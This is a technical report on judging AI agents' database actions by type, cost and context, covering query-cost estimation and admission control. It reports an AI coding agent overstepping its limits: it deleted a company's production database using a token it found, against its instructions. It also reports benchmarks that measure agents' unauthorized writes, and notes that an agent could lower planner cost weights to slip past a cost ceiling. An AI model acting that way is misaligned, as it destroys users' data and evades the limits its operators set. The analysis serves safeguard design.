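With these numbers, taking the tables into account makes the rule forty times as precise, though it still blocks 49 harmless reads for every harmful one. The rule must also use the current load to avoid most of the remaining errors. Neither refined rule prevents the fifth outage, which might come from a small read that arrives after thousands like it, when the server is almost full. A cap on total consumption would then be a more natural remedy.

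An action's arguments can also mislead about how much it will consume. A row limit usually restricts how many rows a query returns, but the database may have to read far more. Without a suitable index, for example, it has to read every order to find the ten largest. Table names are also unreliable, because fetching one row from an enormous table can be quick, while pairing every row of two modest tables with 100,000 rows each produces ten billion pairs. Query text alone has also proved a poor predictor of memory overload. A rule to separate small reads from large ones therefore needs an estimate of the work involved, based on what the tables contain.

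Refinement works best for queries so large that the load hardly matters. The runaway pairing of two huge tables in the tests by Wang and colleagues would be a bad idea at any hour, and a rule against combining large tables like this would rarely block anything useful. The shop's join is harder to handle this way because it is a reasonable query run at a bad time.

An administrator could also forbid large joins during business hours, using the time of day as a rough substitute for load. This would probably prevent the shop's outage, but it would fail during a midnight sale and block harmless work on a quiet afternoon. Measuring the load directly would be better, but the rule would then depend on the system as well as the request, making it a simple form of admission control rather than a type rule.

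### The same final action, with a different history

Some experimental evidence suggests that actions alone can be a poor guide to harm. For *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 sequences of office work that end in a violation of company policy, and paired each with a harmless sequence ending in the same action. In one pair, an agent submits a form to a marketing partner. The harmless form contains only aggregate statistics, while the other combines customers' identities with their purchase histories, which the policy forbids. In another, the agent publishes a product update with or without the required approval.

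Cong and colleagues then compared two automated reviewers based on the same language model. The first received only the final action, including its arguments and visible content, and detected 9% of the violations. The second also received the earlier steps and relevant records, worked out the state those steps had produced, and detected 96%. It wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless sequences. With four other models, the first reviewer detected 7% to 13% of the violations and the second detected 88% to 97%.

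The way cases were selected for the benchmark partly explains the gap, as Cong and colleagues acknowledge. They included a case only if the final action looked harmless or ambiguous by itself and the reconstructed state revealed the violation. This made a large gap almost certain, and the 9% is not an estimate of how many violations an action-level check would catch in ordinary work.

An existing rule-based safeguard had access to the earlier steps but didn't work out the resulting state, and it missed 92% of these violations. GuardAgent, which reasons about the whole sequence, missed 39%. Access to the earlier steps therefore seems to be of limited use unless the safeguard also interprets them.

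Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by a marketing agent at an online retailer. The reviewer given the reconstructed state detected violations at a rate 49 percentage points higher than the one given only the action. This result is probably closer to what a company would see, since the cases came from actual work. However, it isn't an independent check, because an earlier audit in the same setting had inspired the benchmark. The reviewers also worked from records after the fact and did not block any actions.

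These violations all involve leaked data, phishing messages or an agent that drifts from its assigned goal. None involves overload, so the figures can't be applied to the shop's query. A reviewer can check an agent's history to see whether a manager approved an update, but the load on the shop's database comes mostly from customers, whose orders don't appear in that history. To assess overload, the reviewer would need live measurements from the server.

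Even with a reviewer this good, most alarms would be false when harmful reads are rare. If it caught 96% of harmful reads and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones, it would catch nearly all of the five harmful reads in the earlier example but raise 600 false alarms, for a precision of 0.8%. It would also be slow, since each review in the company audit typically took 430 milliseconds, 43 times as long as a ten-millisecond read. Cong and colleagues sensibly suggest reviewing actions with outside effects before they run, and lower-risk internal actions afterward or by sampling. The shop's join would probably fall into the lower-risk group.

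### The PocketOS deletion

An action's type is a much better guide to its harm when the operation itself destroys something. On April 24, 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment (a copy used for testing), it found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

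The agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held production data. The deletion took nine seconds and, as far as Crane could tell, also removed the backups. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

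The operation's name, volumeDelete, was enough to justify caution. The danger did not depend on how busy the server was or how much processor time the request used. Companies presumably seldom delete production volumes, so requiring a person to confirm each deletion would have interrupted little legitimate work.

The token allowed the request because it did not distinguish between operations. Crane had created it to add and remove custom web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token covered the whole account and that Railway's API ran any operation an authenticated caller requested.

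The two accounts disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. As Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens limit where the holder can act but not which operations they can perform there. A token for the staging environment alone would probably have prevented the deletion, but a production token created for managing domains might not have, since it could still have allowed the holder to delete production volumes. Railway also had more specific permissions, but designed them for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

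The deletion was therefore permitted only in the sense that no enforced rule blocked it. The agent's written instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the token system and the programming interface should enforce the limits. Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it, but if this one is right, the agent misjudged the target rather than the type of operation. The request identified the volume by a string of characters that didn't show whether it held test data or a company's bookings, so enforcing a rule that allowed deletions only in staging would have required looking up what the volume held.

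Railway recovered the data, according to an April 27 post by Crane that Tom's Hardware reported. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could reverse them, and the company extended the delay to its API. This rule is based on the type of action. It needs no estimate of which deletions are harmful, because waiting two days to free some storage has little downside. An undo period doesn't help the shop, because its customers have already left by the time anyone cancels the query.

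### Unauthorized writes

For more ordinary changes, the type of action is again only a partial guide to harm. *SABench*, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), tests whether agents make changes the user did not authorize while carrying out harmless requests. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also comments on an internal ticket. In another, the user asks it to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two such messages, and the agent picks one without asking.

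Each task comes with a list of authorized writes. A program extracts the successful writes from the agent's record, removes those on the list and a few routine bookkeeping changes, and counts the rest as collateral damage. Eleven models each attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorized write. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks.

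The overall rate depends heavily on the 45 ambiguous tasks, where any write before a clarifying question counts as a violation, even if the agent guesses correctly. The violation rate was 38.8% on these tasks and 8.4% on the others. The benchmark also measures whether a write was authorized, not how much harm it did, so an unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts the same as a message to the wrong customer.

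A rule that required confirmation for every write would flag all of these violations, but it would also flag every reply and calendar change that the user had requested. Distinguishing violations from requested writes requires knowing the target of the write and the scope of the request. Violations were about twice as common when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records spread across several tools, as when it stood alone or only involved people outside the organization. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only an association, but it suggests that the context of a write matters as well as its type.

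*SABench* cannot detect harm from reading, because its scoring program discards reads before it checks for damage. An agent that searched a mailbox a thousand times before sending the correct reply would receive the same score as one that searched it once. The benchmark's limit of 16 steps per run would normally stop such a search early, but an agent in ordinary use may have no step limit.

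## How databases estimate the cost of a query, and how far they err

Most relational databases estimate how much work a query will take so they can decide how to run it. In PostgreSQL, putting EXPLAIN in front of a query displays the estimate. A permission check that had to distinguish a ten-millisecond lookup from a 30-second join could therefore start from this estimate, which is easy to obtain. The estimate may mislead because the database misjudged how many rows the query would handle, because the formula that converts rows into cost is crude, or because the machine is busier than usual, and these errors differ greatly in size.

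### From a query to a plan

A query in SQL, the language most databases use, describes the result a user wants but not the steps that produce it. A component called the planner, or optimizer, chooses the steps. Suppose a query asks for the orders of customers in Toronto. The database could read the whole customer table and keep the matching rows, or use an index on the city column to find them directly. It could then look up each customer's orders one at a time, or read the whole orders table and match the two sets in memory. It could also start with the orders instead of the customers.

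Every combination returns the same answer, but at very different speeds. Leis, Gubichev and colleagues generated 10,000 random plans for each test query in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015). On average, the worst plan cost about 100 times as much as the best when the tables had no indexes, and about 48,000 times as much when they had many.

PostgreSQL's planner finds the lowest-cost way to read each table, then to join each pair of tables. It uses those results to join groups of three, and continues until a plan covers the whole query. At each stage it estimates how many rows a step will produce (the cardinality estimate), uses that number to calculate a cost, and drops the higher-cost alternatives. The database then runs the plan with the lowest total cost.

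### Estimating the rows

For each column, PostgreSQL stores the most common values and their frequencies, a histogram of the values, and an estimate of how many distinct values there are. It computes all of these from a sample of the table. To estimate the size of a join between tables A and B, it uses the formula

rows in the join = (rows in A × rows in B) / max(distinct values in A, distinct values in B)

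where the distinct values are those of the column that links the tables. If 10 million customers have placed 50 million orders, and every customer has placed at least one, the formula gives 50 million rows. This is correct, since each order belongs to one customer.

The method assumes that values outside the list of common ones are equally frequent, that every value in the smaller set has a match in the larger, and that conditions are independent. The last assumption often fails in real data. Suppose 1% of the 10 million customers live in Toronto and 2% live in Canada. PostgreSQL multiplies the two shares to get 0.02% and estimates that 2,000 customers meet both conditions. But if every Toronto in the table is the Canadian one, all 100,000 Toronto customers meet both.

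The usual measure of such a mistake is the q-error, the factor by which an estimate is off in either direction:

q-error = max(estimate / truth, truth / estimate)

The q-error here is 100,000 / 2,000 = 50, and a perfect estimate would have a q-error of 1. An estimate of five million rows would also have a q-error of 50. In a permission check, an underestimate lets a heavy query through, while an overestimate stops a light one. The q-error alone therefore doesn't show whether a check would have poor recall or poor precision.

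Some databases can store statistics on combinations of columns, which would correct the Toronto estimate. In the systems that Leis and colleagues tested, these features were off by default or not fully automatic.

### From rows to cost

To compare plans, the planner has to put reading from disk and processing in memory on one scale. Wu (2015), in *Sampling-Based Query Execution Time Prediction and Query Re-Optimization*, describes how PostgreSQL does this. The cost of each step is a weighted sum of five quantities, and the cost of a plan is the sum over its steps:

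cost = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + n₃c₃ + n₄c₄ + n₅c₅

Each n is an estimated count, such as the number of disk pages the step will read, and each c is a fixed weight. The table gives the default weights and the values Wu measured on two computers, all relative to the time it takes to read one page in sequence.

| Operation | Default weight | One computer | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a page in sequence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
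| Read a page at random | 4 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| Process a row | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0028 |
| Process an index entry | 0.005 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| Perform a basic operation, such as a comparison | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 0.0014 |

Suppose the customer table fills 200,000 pages. Reading the whole table and checking both conditions on every row has an estimated cost of 350,000, made up of 200,000 for the pages, 100,000 for the rows and 50,000 for the comparisons. Using an index on city means fetching 100,000 customers. If each is on a different page, the random reads alone cost 400,000, so with the default weights the planner reads the whole table.

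Whether the default weights lead to the faster plan depends on the hardware. With the weights measured on the computer where a random read took only 1.2 times as long as a sequential one, the index would cost about 120,000 and the full read 270,000, so the default weights lead to the slower plan. With the weights measured on the other computer, the index would cost about 970,000 and the full read 256,000, so the default choice is right.

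### Good enough for ranking plans

The unit in this example is nominally one sequential page read, but PostgreSQL doesn't measure how long such a read takes on its machine. A cost of 350,000 could mean a few seconds on one server and a minute on another. PostgreSQL would still choose the same plan if every cost were ten times too high. *Can the Optimizer Cost be Used to Predict Query Execution Times?* (2019) points out that a cost model only needs to rank competing plans correctly, and says PostgreSQL's figure is not a serious attempt to predict time.

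Comparing the costs of different queries is riskier. *Auto-WLM* (Saxena, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons, based on experience with Amazon Redshift, a cloud data warehouse. Two plans that should take the same time can have similar costs even if one needs far more memory. Engineers also tend to adjust the cost model to get the planner to use a new feature, which can improve the choice of plans but makes the cost less meaningful. Reynolds, in *Behind the scenes*, adds that the relationship between PostgreSQL's cost and actual resource use depends heavily on the query, the server and the server's other work.

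A planner can also choose the best plan and still badly underestimate its cost. Suppose that looking up one customer's orders costs 10 units and reading the whole orders table costs 300,000. With the mistaken estimate of 2,000 customers, the planner expects individual lookups to cost 20,000 and chooses them. With 100,000 customers, they actually cost a million, which is more than three times the cost of reading the table and 50 times the forecast. If reading the table cost two million instead, lookups would be the right choice for either number of customers, but the forecast would still be wrong by a factor of 50.

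### How errors multiply through joins

A planner uses the estimated result of one join as the input to the next, so early errors carry over. Ioannidis and Christodoulakis (1991), in *On the Propagation of Errors in the Size of Join Results*, worked out how they combine when several tables share a linking column. For a particular value of that column, let dⱼ be the relative error in table j, so that 1 + dⱼ is the true number of rows with that value divided by the estimated number. The error D in the number of joined rows with that value is then given by

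1 + D = (1 + d₀)(1 + d₁) … (1 + d_N)

for a query with N joins and therefore N + 1 tables. If a popular product appears twice as often as estimated in each of three tables, joining them produces eight times as many rows for that product as estimated. With six tables, the factor is 64.

Even a small departure from uniformity can cause large errors when a query joins many tables. Ioannidis and Christodoulakis consider tables of 10,000 rows with 100 distinct values in the column that links them. A planner that assumes uniformity estimates 100 rows for each value. In their most uneven example, the actual numbers range from about 143 for the most common value to about 90 for the rarest. If the same values are common in every table, their formula implies that a join of five tables has 12% more rows than estimated, a join of ten has nearly twice as many, and a join of twenty has about 22 times as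 many.

These figures describe the unfavorable case, in which the errors are all in the same direction. If a value is more common than expected in one table and rarer than expected in the next, the errors partly cancel. But errors in the same direction are quite plausible, because customers are likely to buy often the products they view often.

### Accuracy on real data

Leis and colleagues measured how large the errors are in practice using the Internet Movie Database, which contains correlations. For example, actors born in Paris are more likely than others to appear in French films. The standard benchmarks were little help because programs generate their data using the same assumptions of uniformity and independence that planners make. The researchers wrote 113 queries with between 3 and 16 joins, each a question that a film enthusiast might ask, and called the set the Join Order Benchmark.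 They then compared over 100,000 row estimates from five database systems with the true counts.

Estimates for single tables were mostly good, with a median q-error close to 1 in all five systems. The largest q-error ranged from 43 in one commercial system to 104,000 in another. Joins were much harder to estimate. The table shows how often an estimate was wrong by a factor of ten or more.

| Number of joins | PostgreSQL | Best commercial system |
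|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% |

Every system routinely made errors of a factor of 1,000 or more. Most were underestimates, as expected when conditions overlap, and underestimates are more dangerous for a check meant to catch heavy queries. Some errors also varied with the order in which a query listed its tables and conditions. For one query with two joins and a true count of 2,600 rows, PostgreSQL estimated 3, 9, 128 or 310 depending on that order.

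When Leis and colleagues replaced PostgreSQL's estimates of the number of distinct values with exact counts, it underestimated join sizes even more. The original estimates had been too low, which happened to raise the join estimates closer to the true sizes.

The researchers measured the effect on speed by modifying PostgreSQL to accept the true row counts and comparing the resulting plans with its usual ones. With PostgreSQL's own estimates, 38% of queries had running times within about 10% of those with the true counts. More than a third took at least twice as long, and about 5% took over 100 times as long. An agent's query may therefore be slow because the database chose a bad plan for a reasonable request.

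Many of the worst slowdowns could be avoided without better estimates. PostgreSQL sometimes chose a join method that compares every row of one input with every row of the other, because its row estimate was very low. This method rarely saves much time even when the estimate is right. After Leis and colleagues disabled it and let the database enlarge its in-memory tables as needed, fewer than 4% of queries took more than twice as long as with the true row counts. Adding more indexes gave the planner more bad plans to choose from, and that share rose to 40%. A database can run most queries reasonably well despite poor estimates, but these changes don't make the estimates more useful for forecasting.

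The cost formula was a much smaller source of error. With the true row counts, a straight line fitted to PostgreSQL's costs predicted running time with a median error of 38%, which fell to 30% after the researchers adjusted the weights for data held in memory. A far simpler formula that only counted rows led to plans about as good as the adjusted formula did. These errors are small enough for many purposes, such as a check that has to distinguish a ten-millisecond query from a 30-second one. But the true row counts came from running the queries, so a planner would not have them in advance.

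In *Still Asking*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) revisited these results after ten years. They claim only that a database has no good reason to handle their hand-written queries badly, not that the queries represent real workloads. They also report that, as joins are added, planners tend to underestimate the number of rows on the film queries but overestimate it on SQLStorm, a newer benchmark whose queries come from language models.

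### Predicting running time

Before 2013, researchers had mostly given up on predicting a query's running time from the planner's cost estimate. In one earlier experiment, multiplying the estimate by a constant gave an average error of 120%. *Predicting Query Execution Time* (Wu, Chi and colleagues, 2013) argued that the errors came from the planner's weights and row counts, and that both could be corrected. Wu's thesis covers this work in detail.

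To correct the weights, Wu ran simple queries on the machine itself. One query returned every row of a table already in memory, so its running time depended only on how long the machine took to process each row. Another counted the same rows, and the difference between the two running times gave the time taken by a basic operation. Five kinds of query were enough to find all five weights. The procedure usually took less than an hour and needed repeating only when the hardware or software changed.

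To correct the row counts, the database kept small random samples of its tables. Once the planner had chosen a plan, the database ran that plan on the samples and scaled up the results. A 1% sample of the customer table would contain about 1,000 customers in Toronto, all of them also in Canada, so scaling up by 100 would give the correct figure of about 100,000. The database sampled only for the chosen plan because sampling would be too slow for the thousands of plans that a planner may consider. On a ten-gigabyte database, a 5% sample gave predictions close to those from the true counts and added less than 4% to the running time on average. But when very few rows match, the sample may contain none of them.

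Wu compared this approach with machine-learning models on queries from a standard benchmark, TPC-H, in which each template produces many similar queries. For each template, the models learned from the other templates and then predicted the running times of its queries. The corrected cost model was always competitive and often much better. One learned model had an average error of 3% on one template and 1,216% on another. Another model's error on a single template rose from 44% to 287% when it learned from ten templates instead of twenty.

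This is good evidence that a calibrated cost model can predict running time under very favorable conditions. TPC-H is one of the synthetic benchmarks that Leis and colleagues consider unrealistically easy, although Wu also used a version with uneven data. Each query ran alone on the machine. In the tests on the larger database, Wu stopped any query that ran for more than an hour, which excluded some templates from the comparison, even though long queries are the ones an operator would most want to predict.

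Wu also considered queries that run at the same time. Each query still processes the same number of pages and rows, but the time for each operation changes, so the thesis adds models of queueing and shared memory to adjust the weights. A forecast of how long the shop's join will run therefore has to account for the other load on the database, and even then it doesn't directly measure how long customers would wait.

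Some errors are unavoidable, so a forecast is more useful if it comes with a measure of its reliability. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty Aware Query Execution Time Prediction*, treat the row counts and weights as uncertain and calculate a range of likely running times. The predicted errors correlated strongly with the actual ones. With such a range, an operator could be more cautious about a query that will probably take one second but might take an hour than about one that will almost certainly take one second.

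### Predictors that learn from past queries

Machine learning could replace either the row estimates or the prediction of running time. Some learned estimators train on past queries and their true row counts. Others model the data itself, including the relationships between columns, so they could learn that Toronto customers live in Canada. In their 2025 retrospective, Leis and colleagues cite several independent studies in which learned methods estimated row counts more accurately than traditional ones on benchmarks. They also list practical drawbacks, such as slow training, difficulty adapting when data changes, and errors that are hard to anticipate. They warn that researchers may have fitted their methods too closely to the small film database, and note that learned methods have not replaced traditional ones in real systems.

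Predictors of running time have had more success in production. By 2023, Redshift was using one to help schedule every query. Saxena and colleagues describe it as a small model that each customer's database trains on its own recent queries. Its inputs come from the planner and include the unreliable row estimates. These estimates are still useful because the planner makes the same mistake each time it receives the same query. If queries with a particular wrong estimate have always taken two minutes, the model can learn to predict two minutes.

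An early version of the model predicted that long queries would be short. Most Redshift queries finish in under two seconds, so a training set of the most recent queries contained almost only short ones. The engineers fixed this by reserving part of the training set for each range of running times, so that new short queries no longer replaced the rare long ones.

Saxena and colleagues tested the improved model on five million queries from Redshift customers. For queries that took between one and two minutes, the median error was 20 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for a simple prediction based on the planner's cost estimate. Longer queries were harder to predict, and among those that took more than five minutes, one prediction in ten was wrong by about 1,000 seconds or more.

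Saxena and colleagues also measured how well the model separated short queries from long ones, using a benchmark with three terabytes of data. Of the 1,165 queries that the model classed as short, 267 (23%) were actually long. The paper reports these errors as 5% of all queries. On a smaller version of the benchmark, 3% of the queries classed as short were actually long. The share was higher on the larger database largely because most queries there were long.

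Wu, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Stage*, describe a newer Redshift predictor that tries up to three methods in turn:

1. If the database has recently run exactly the same query, the predictor returns the time it took.
2. Otherwise, a small model trained on that customer's queries makes a prediction and estimates how uncertain it is.
3. If the small model is uncertain and expects the query to take more than a couple of seconds, a larger model trained on many customers' databases makes the prediction instead.

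The larger model can take up to 100 milliseconds, which is too long for the many queries that finish sooner. In a simulation using 300 of Redshift's most heavily billed databases, the new predictor reduced users' average wait for a query by 20% compared with its predecessor. The gain is useful for scheduling, but it doesn't establish how often the predictor would recognize a dangerous query.

The design depends heavily on queries being repeated. On average, more than 60% of Redshift queries are identical to one from the previous 24 hours, typically because a dashboard or report has refreshed. But on 40% of the databases, more than half of each day's queries were new, and 13% of the databases had no repeats.

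### New databases and very expensive queries

Pathak (2026), in *Pre-Execution Query Slot-Time Prediction in Cloud Data Warehouses*, tested how well a learned predictor transfers to unfamiliar data. The model predicted how much computing capacity, in slot-minutes, a query would use on BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Pathak trained it on 749 queries from seven deployments of one company's analytics system and tested it on 746 from two others. The model's inputs were the query's text, a complexity score and the expected data volume, but not the current load.

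Over the whole test set, the average error was 1.17 slot-minutes, compared with 5.96 for a baseline that always guessed the average. Most of the test queries used almost nothing, which made them easy to predict. For the 282 that used a measurable amount, the error was 3.10, compared with 4.95 for the baseline.

For the 22 largest queries, each of which used at least 20 slot-minutes, the model's average error was 19.45 slot-minutes and the baseline's was 16.48. The baseline was probably the average of these 22 queries, which nobody would know beforehand, so its lower error doesn't show that the model did worse than a blind guess. Pathak describes the baseline as the average of the whole test set, which was 4.5 slot-minutes. But a guess of 4.5 would be too low by at least 15.5 for each of these queries, and by about 120 for the largest, which used about 125, so its average error would be over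 20.

Even so, the model consistently underestimated these queries, by amounts comparable to the size of the smaller ones. Pathak attributes this to conditions that only become apparent while a query runs, such as competition for capacity and unevenly distributed data. A shortage of large queries to learn from could have the same effect, as it did in Redshift, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Pathak also excluded queries that reached the time limit. The result is only suggestive because it comes from 22 queries at one company, but it is consistent with Redshift, where the largest queries were also the hardest to predict.

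### Queries written by agents

None of these studies measured how accurately databases predict the load from queries that agents write during a task. SQLStorm comes closest because language models wrote its queries, but they did so for a benchmark, not to answer a user's question. Conclusions about agents are therefore mostly inference.

Predictions are likely to be worse for agents' queries. An agent that composes a new query for each question will seldom repeat an earlier one exactly, so stored running times will rarely help. Models that learn to correct the planner's recurring errors are also less useful if each query produces a different error. In Wu's experiments, learned predictors were least reliable on kinds of query they hadn't been trained on. An agent's workload may also change suddenly when its operator installs a new language model, and Redshift's older predictor was unreliable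 after sudden workload changes until its training data reflected the new workload.

But a query with new wording can still repeat earlier work. Most of the work in the repeated attempts that Liu and colleagues studied was duplicated, and a predictor that compares query plans could recognize much of this repetition, even if one that compares text could not. Saxena and colleagues also found that Redshift queries very rarely join tables in a combination that the database has never run before. An agent exploring an unfamiliar database would probably try new combinations more often, but many of its exploratory queries are likely to be small, and a large relative error in the estimate for a small query does little harm.

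An operator could measure how far the estimates err by recording the estimated and actual consumption of each of an agent's queries. The errors on the few heaviest queries would be more informative than the average error, since a predictor can be accurate on average and still underestimate a query that halts operations.

A database could also calculate an upper limit on the number of rows instead of a best guess. Leis and colleagues describe methods that derive such limits from statistics about the data, without needing past queries. If the limit is low, the query can't produce an unexpectedly large result, however unusual its wording. But the limits are often far above the true number, so a check that refused every query with a high limit would also stop many harmless ones. The limits would be more useful for identifying queries that can safely skip further checks.

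## Admission control: deciding before a query runs

Admission control decides, before a query starts, whether to run, queue, redirect or refuse it. The decision is based on a forecast of what the query will consume, which may be wrong, and the consequences of a mistake depend on which action was chosen.

| Decision | What happens | Cost of a mistaken forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The query starts immediately | A heavy query slows other work |
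| Queue | The query waits for capacity | A light query finishes late |
| Redirect | Another machine runs the query | The operator pays for capacity it didn't need |
| Refuse | The client receives an error | A useful query goes unanswered, or the agent tries again |

A mistaken refusal is usually worse than a mistaken delay, so a forecast that is too unreliable for refusing queries may still be good enough for queueing them.

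A timeout cancels any query that has run for too long, so it needs no forecast, but by then the query has already used the resources. Suppose the shop sets a limit of five seconds, and the agent's 30-second join fully occupies the server from the queueing example while 95 requests arrive each second. When the database cancels the join, 475 requests are waiting. The line then shrinks by five requests a second, so the server needs another 95 seconds to catch up, and the join has delayed about 9,500 requests. Without a timeout, it would have delayed 57,000. But the manager still has no answer, and a second attempt would delay just as many requests as the first. The timeout would also cancel the join at three in the morning, when running it would harm nobody.

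Reynolds criticizes both PostgreSQL's timeout setting and the Linux feature cgroups on these grounds. Cgroups lets every task start and then gives low-priority tasks a smaller share of the machine's resources. If the database refuses a query in advance, it uses only the resources needed to plan the query and make the decision. Timeouts are still useful as a backstop because any forecast will miss some heavy queries.

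### A fixed cost ceiling

The simplest rule, used by the PostgreSQL add-on pg_plan_filter, compares the planner's cost estimate with a fixed ceiling. The documentation page *pg_plan_filter*, from the PostgreSQL hosting company Supabase, demonstrates it on a table of 10,000 books with a ceiling of 50. Looking up one book has an estimated cost of 2.49, so the query runs. Reading the whole table has an estimated cost of 135, so the database returns an error.

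A realistic ceiling would be much higher. The add-on's documentation, pgexperts' *Plan Filter Module for PostgreSQL*, uses 100,000 as an example. That ceiling would still stop a full read of the shop's customer table, which had an estimated cost of 350,000. An administrator can set a different ceiling for each database user, so an agent could have a lower one than the program that prepares the monthly accounts.

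PostgreSQL's developers had repeatedly declined to build such a ceiling into the database itself. In 2006, Tom Lane, one of the project's leading developers, objected to a proposed version in *Re: statement_cost_limit* because planner estimates were wrong so often that refusing queries based on them would "burn you in both directions". When the idea came up again in June 2010, Lane expanded on the objection in *Re: Admission Control*, arguing that to avoid unexpected failures, an administrator would have to set the ceiling so far above the cost of regular queries that it would be nearly useless.

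If the planner's estimates can be wrong by a factor of q in either direction, an administrator who never wants to refuse a query with a true cost of C or less must set the ceiling to at least qC, because the planner might estimate such a query that high. But a query estimated at qC could have a true cost of q²C, and it would also be admitted. That is 2,500 times C if errors can reach a factor of 50, as in the Toronto example, but only four times C if they can reach a factor of two.

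The objection is strongest for moderately heavy queries such as the shop's join. It applies less to the runaway pairing of two huge tables that Wang and colleagues observed, because the planner can estimate the size of the result by multiplying its row counts for the two tables, which are usually fairly accurate. A generous ceiling would catch these queries. An administrator who can tolerate a few false refusals could also set the ceiling lower than the formula requires. The add-on's documentation states that false refusals will happen and recommends a generous limit.

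The add-on exists partly because PostgreSQL lets outside modules inspect a plan before it runs. In *Re: Mini improvement*, Linnakangas (2008) opposed the feature but supported releasing it as a separate downloadable module. The same discussion, *Mini improvement* (2008), also contains a milder proposal to warn developers on test servers when a query exceeds the limit, so that they would at least look at its plan.

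Later versions of the add-on can also limit the total estimated cost of a transaction. According to *plan_filter*, a documentation page from the PostgreSQL distribution Pigsty, every execution counts toward this total, and undoing part of the transaction doesn't reduce it. But PostgreSQL treats each query as its own transaction unless the client groups them, so if an agent sends 1,000 separate queries, the total restarts from zero with each one.

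Ordinary users need special permission to raise the ceiling, but Pigsty points out that they can lower the planner's cost weights. If an agent divided all of them by ten, the full read of the customer table would have an estimated cost of 35,000 and be allowed under a ceiling of 100,000. Pigsty therefore recommends the add-on against accidental load but not as the only protection against a hostile user. An agent is unlikely to change these settings by accident, but one trying hard to get past an error message might change them.

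The ceiling can also make it harder for an agent to correct a query. With the add-on active, PostgreSQL doesn't display the plan of a query that exceeds the limit. The agent can tell that its query was over the limit, but can't use EXPLAIN to see which step caused the problem.

A fixed ceiling stays the same whether the server is busy or idle. In *Re: Admission Control*, Kirkwood (2010) replied to Lane, drawing on experience building cost limits for Greenplum, a data warehouse based on PostgreSQL. Kirkwood agreed that cost was not an ideal measure but thought it was perhaps better than nothing. An optional setting let a query over the limit run if nothing else was running. This would let the shop's agent run its join on an idle server at night, though Kirkwood warned that the administrator must be confident that no single query can bring the system down.

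Lane thought it might be acceptable to delay queries based on their estimated cost, but wasn't sure what this would achieve. For the shop, a delay until night could solve the whole problem. But Kirkwood pointed out that by the time PostgreSQL has a plan, it has already taken the locks the query needs, and a waiting query would keep holding them. A report that waits until night could hold up a routine upgrade, and the queries behind it, all day. The database could release the locks and plan the query again later, but this would make the system more complicated.

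### Traffic Control

In 2026, PlanetScale, a company that hosts databases, released Database Traffic Control for PostgreSQL. It starts from the same planner cost as pg_plan_filter but uses past queries to convert that cost into time. One of its purposes, according to Lambert's announcement, *Introducing Database Traffic Control*, is to keep AI agents' queries from overwhelming those of human users.

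The conversion relies on query patterns, which are groups of queries that differ only in details such as a city or a date. For each pattern, Reynolds explains, the system keeps one running average of processor time and another of planner cost, both weighted toward recent queries. It then uses their ratio:

k = average processor time / average planner cost

estimated time = k × planner cost of the new query

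The planner estimated 20,000 units for the query about customers in Toronto, Canada, but it took a million. Suppose the query uses ten seconds of processor time and the planner makes the same error on every query with this pattern. Then k is 10/20,000, or 0.0005 seconds per unit, and the next such query gets an estimate of ten seconds. As with Redshift's predictor, using past queries corrects for the planner's recurring mistake.

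The correction fails when the size of the error varies within a pattern. Suppose most queries with this pattern concern small towns, where the planner is accurate and a cost of 20,000 units corresponds to 0.2 seconds. Then k is 0.00001, and the Toronto query gets an estimate of 0.2 seconds instead of ten. A pattern new to the server has no history to correct its estimate. PlanetScale's *Resource budgets*, the product's documentation, describes the estimates as imprecise but expected to improve as a pattern recurs. Agents often write new queries, so they will benefit less from this improvement.

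An operator assigns queries to budgets, for example by database user or by a label that the application attaches. Before a query runs, the system makes three checks on each budget that applies to it:

1. The budget's queries are not already using their maximum share of the server's worker processes.
2. The new query's estimated consumption is below the limit for a single query.
3. The budget has enough unused capacity for the query, given what its other queries have consumed recently.

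The third check uses a leaky bucket. Each query adds its estimated consumption to the bucket as debt, which drains at a constant rate. The system refuses any query that would make the bucket overflow.

Suppose the agent's bucket holds 10 CPU-seconds (a CPU-second is one second of work by one processor) and drains at 0.5 CPU-seconds per second. The agent sends 20 queries a second, each of which uses 0.2 CPU-seconds. Together they add 4 CPU-seconds of debt per second, so the debt grows by 3.5 per second after drainage. The time until the bucket is full is

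10 / (20 × 0.2 − 0.5) = 10 / 3.5 ≈ 2.9 seconds

By then about 57 queries have run. After that, the drain makes room for only 2.5 queries a second, so the system refuses the other 17.5. No single query used many resources, and only about four would have been running at any moment, so the first two checks might well have let them all through.

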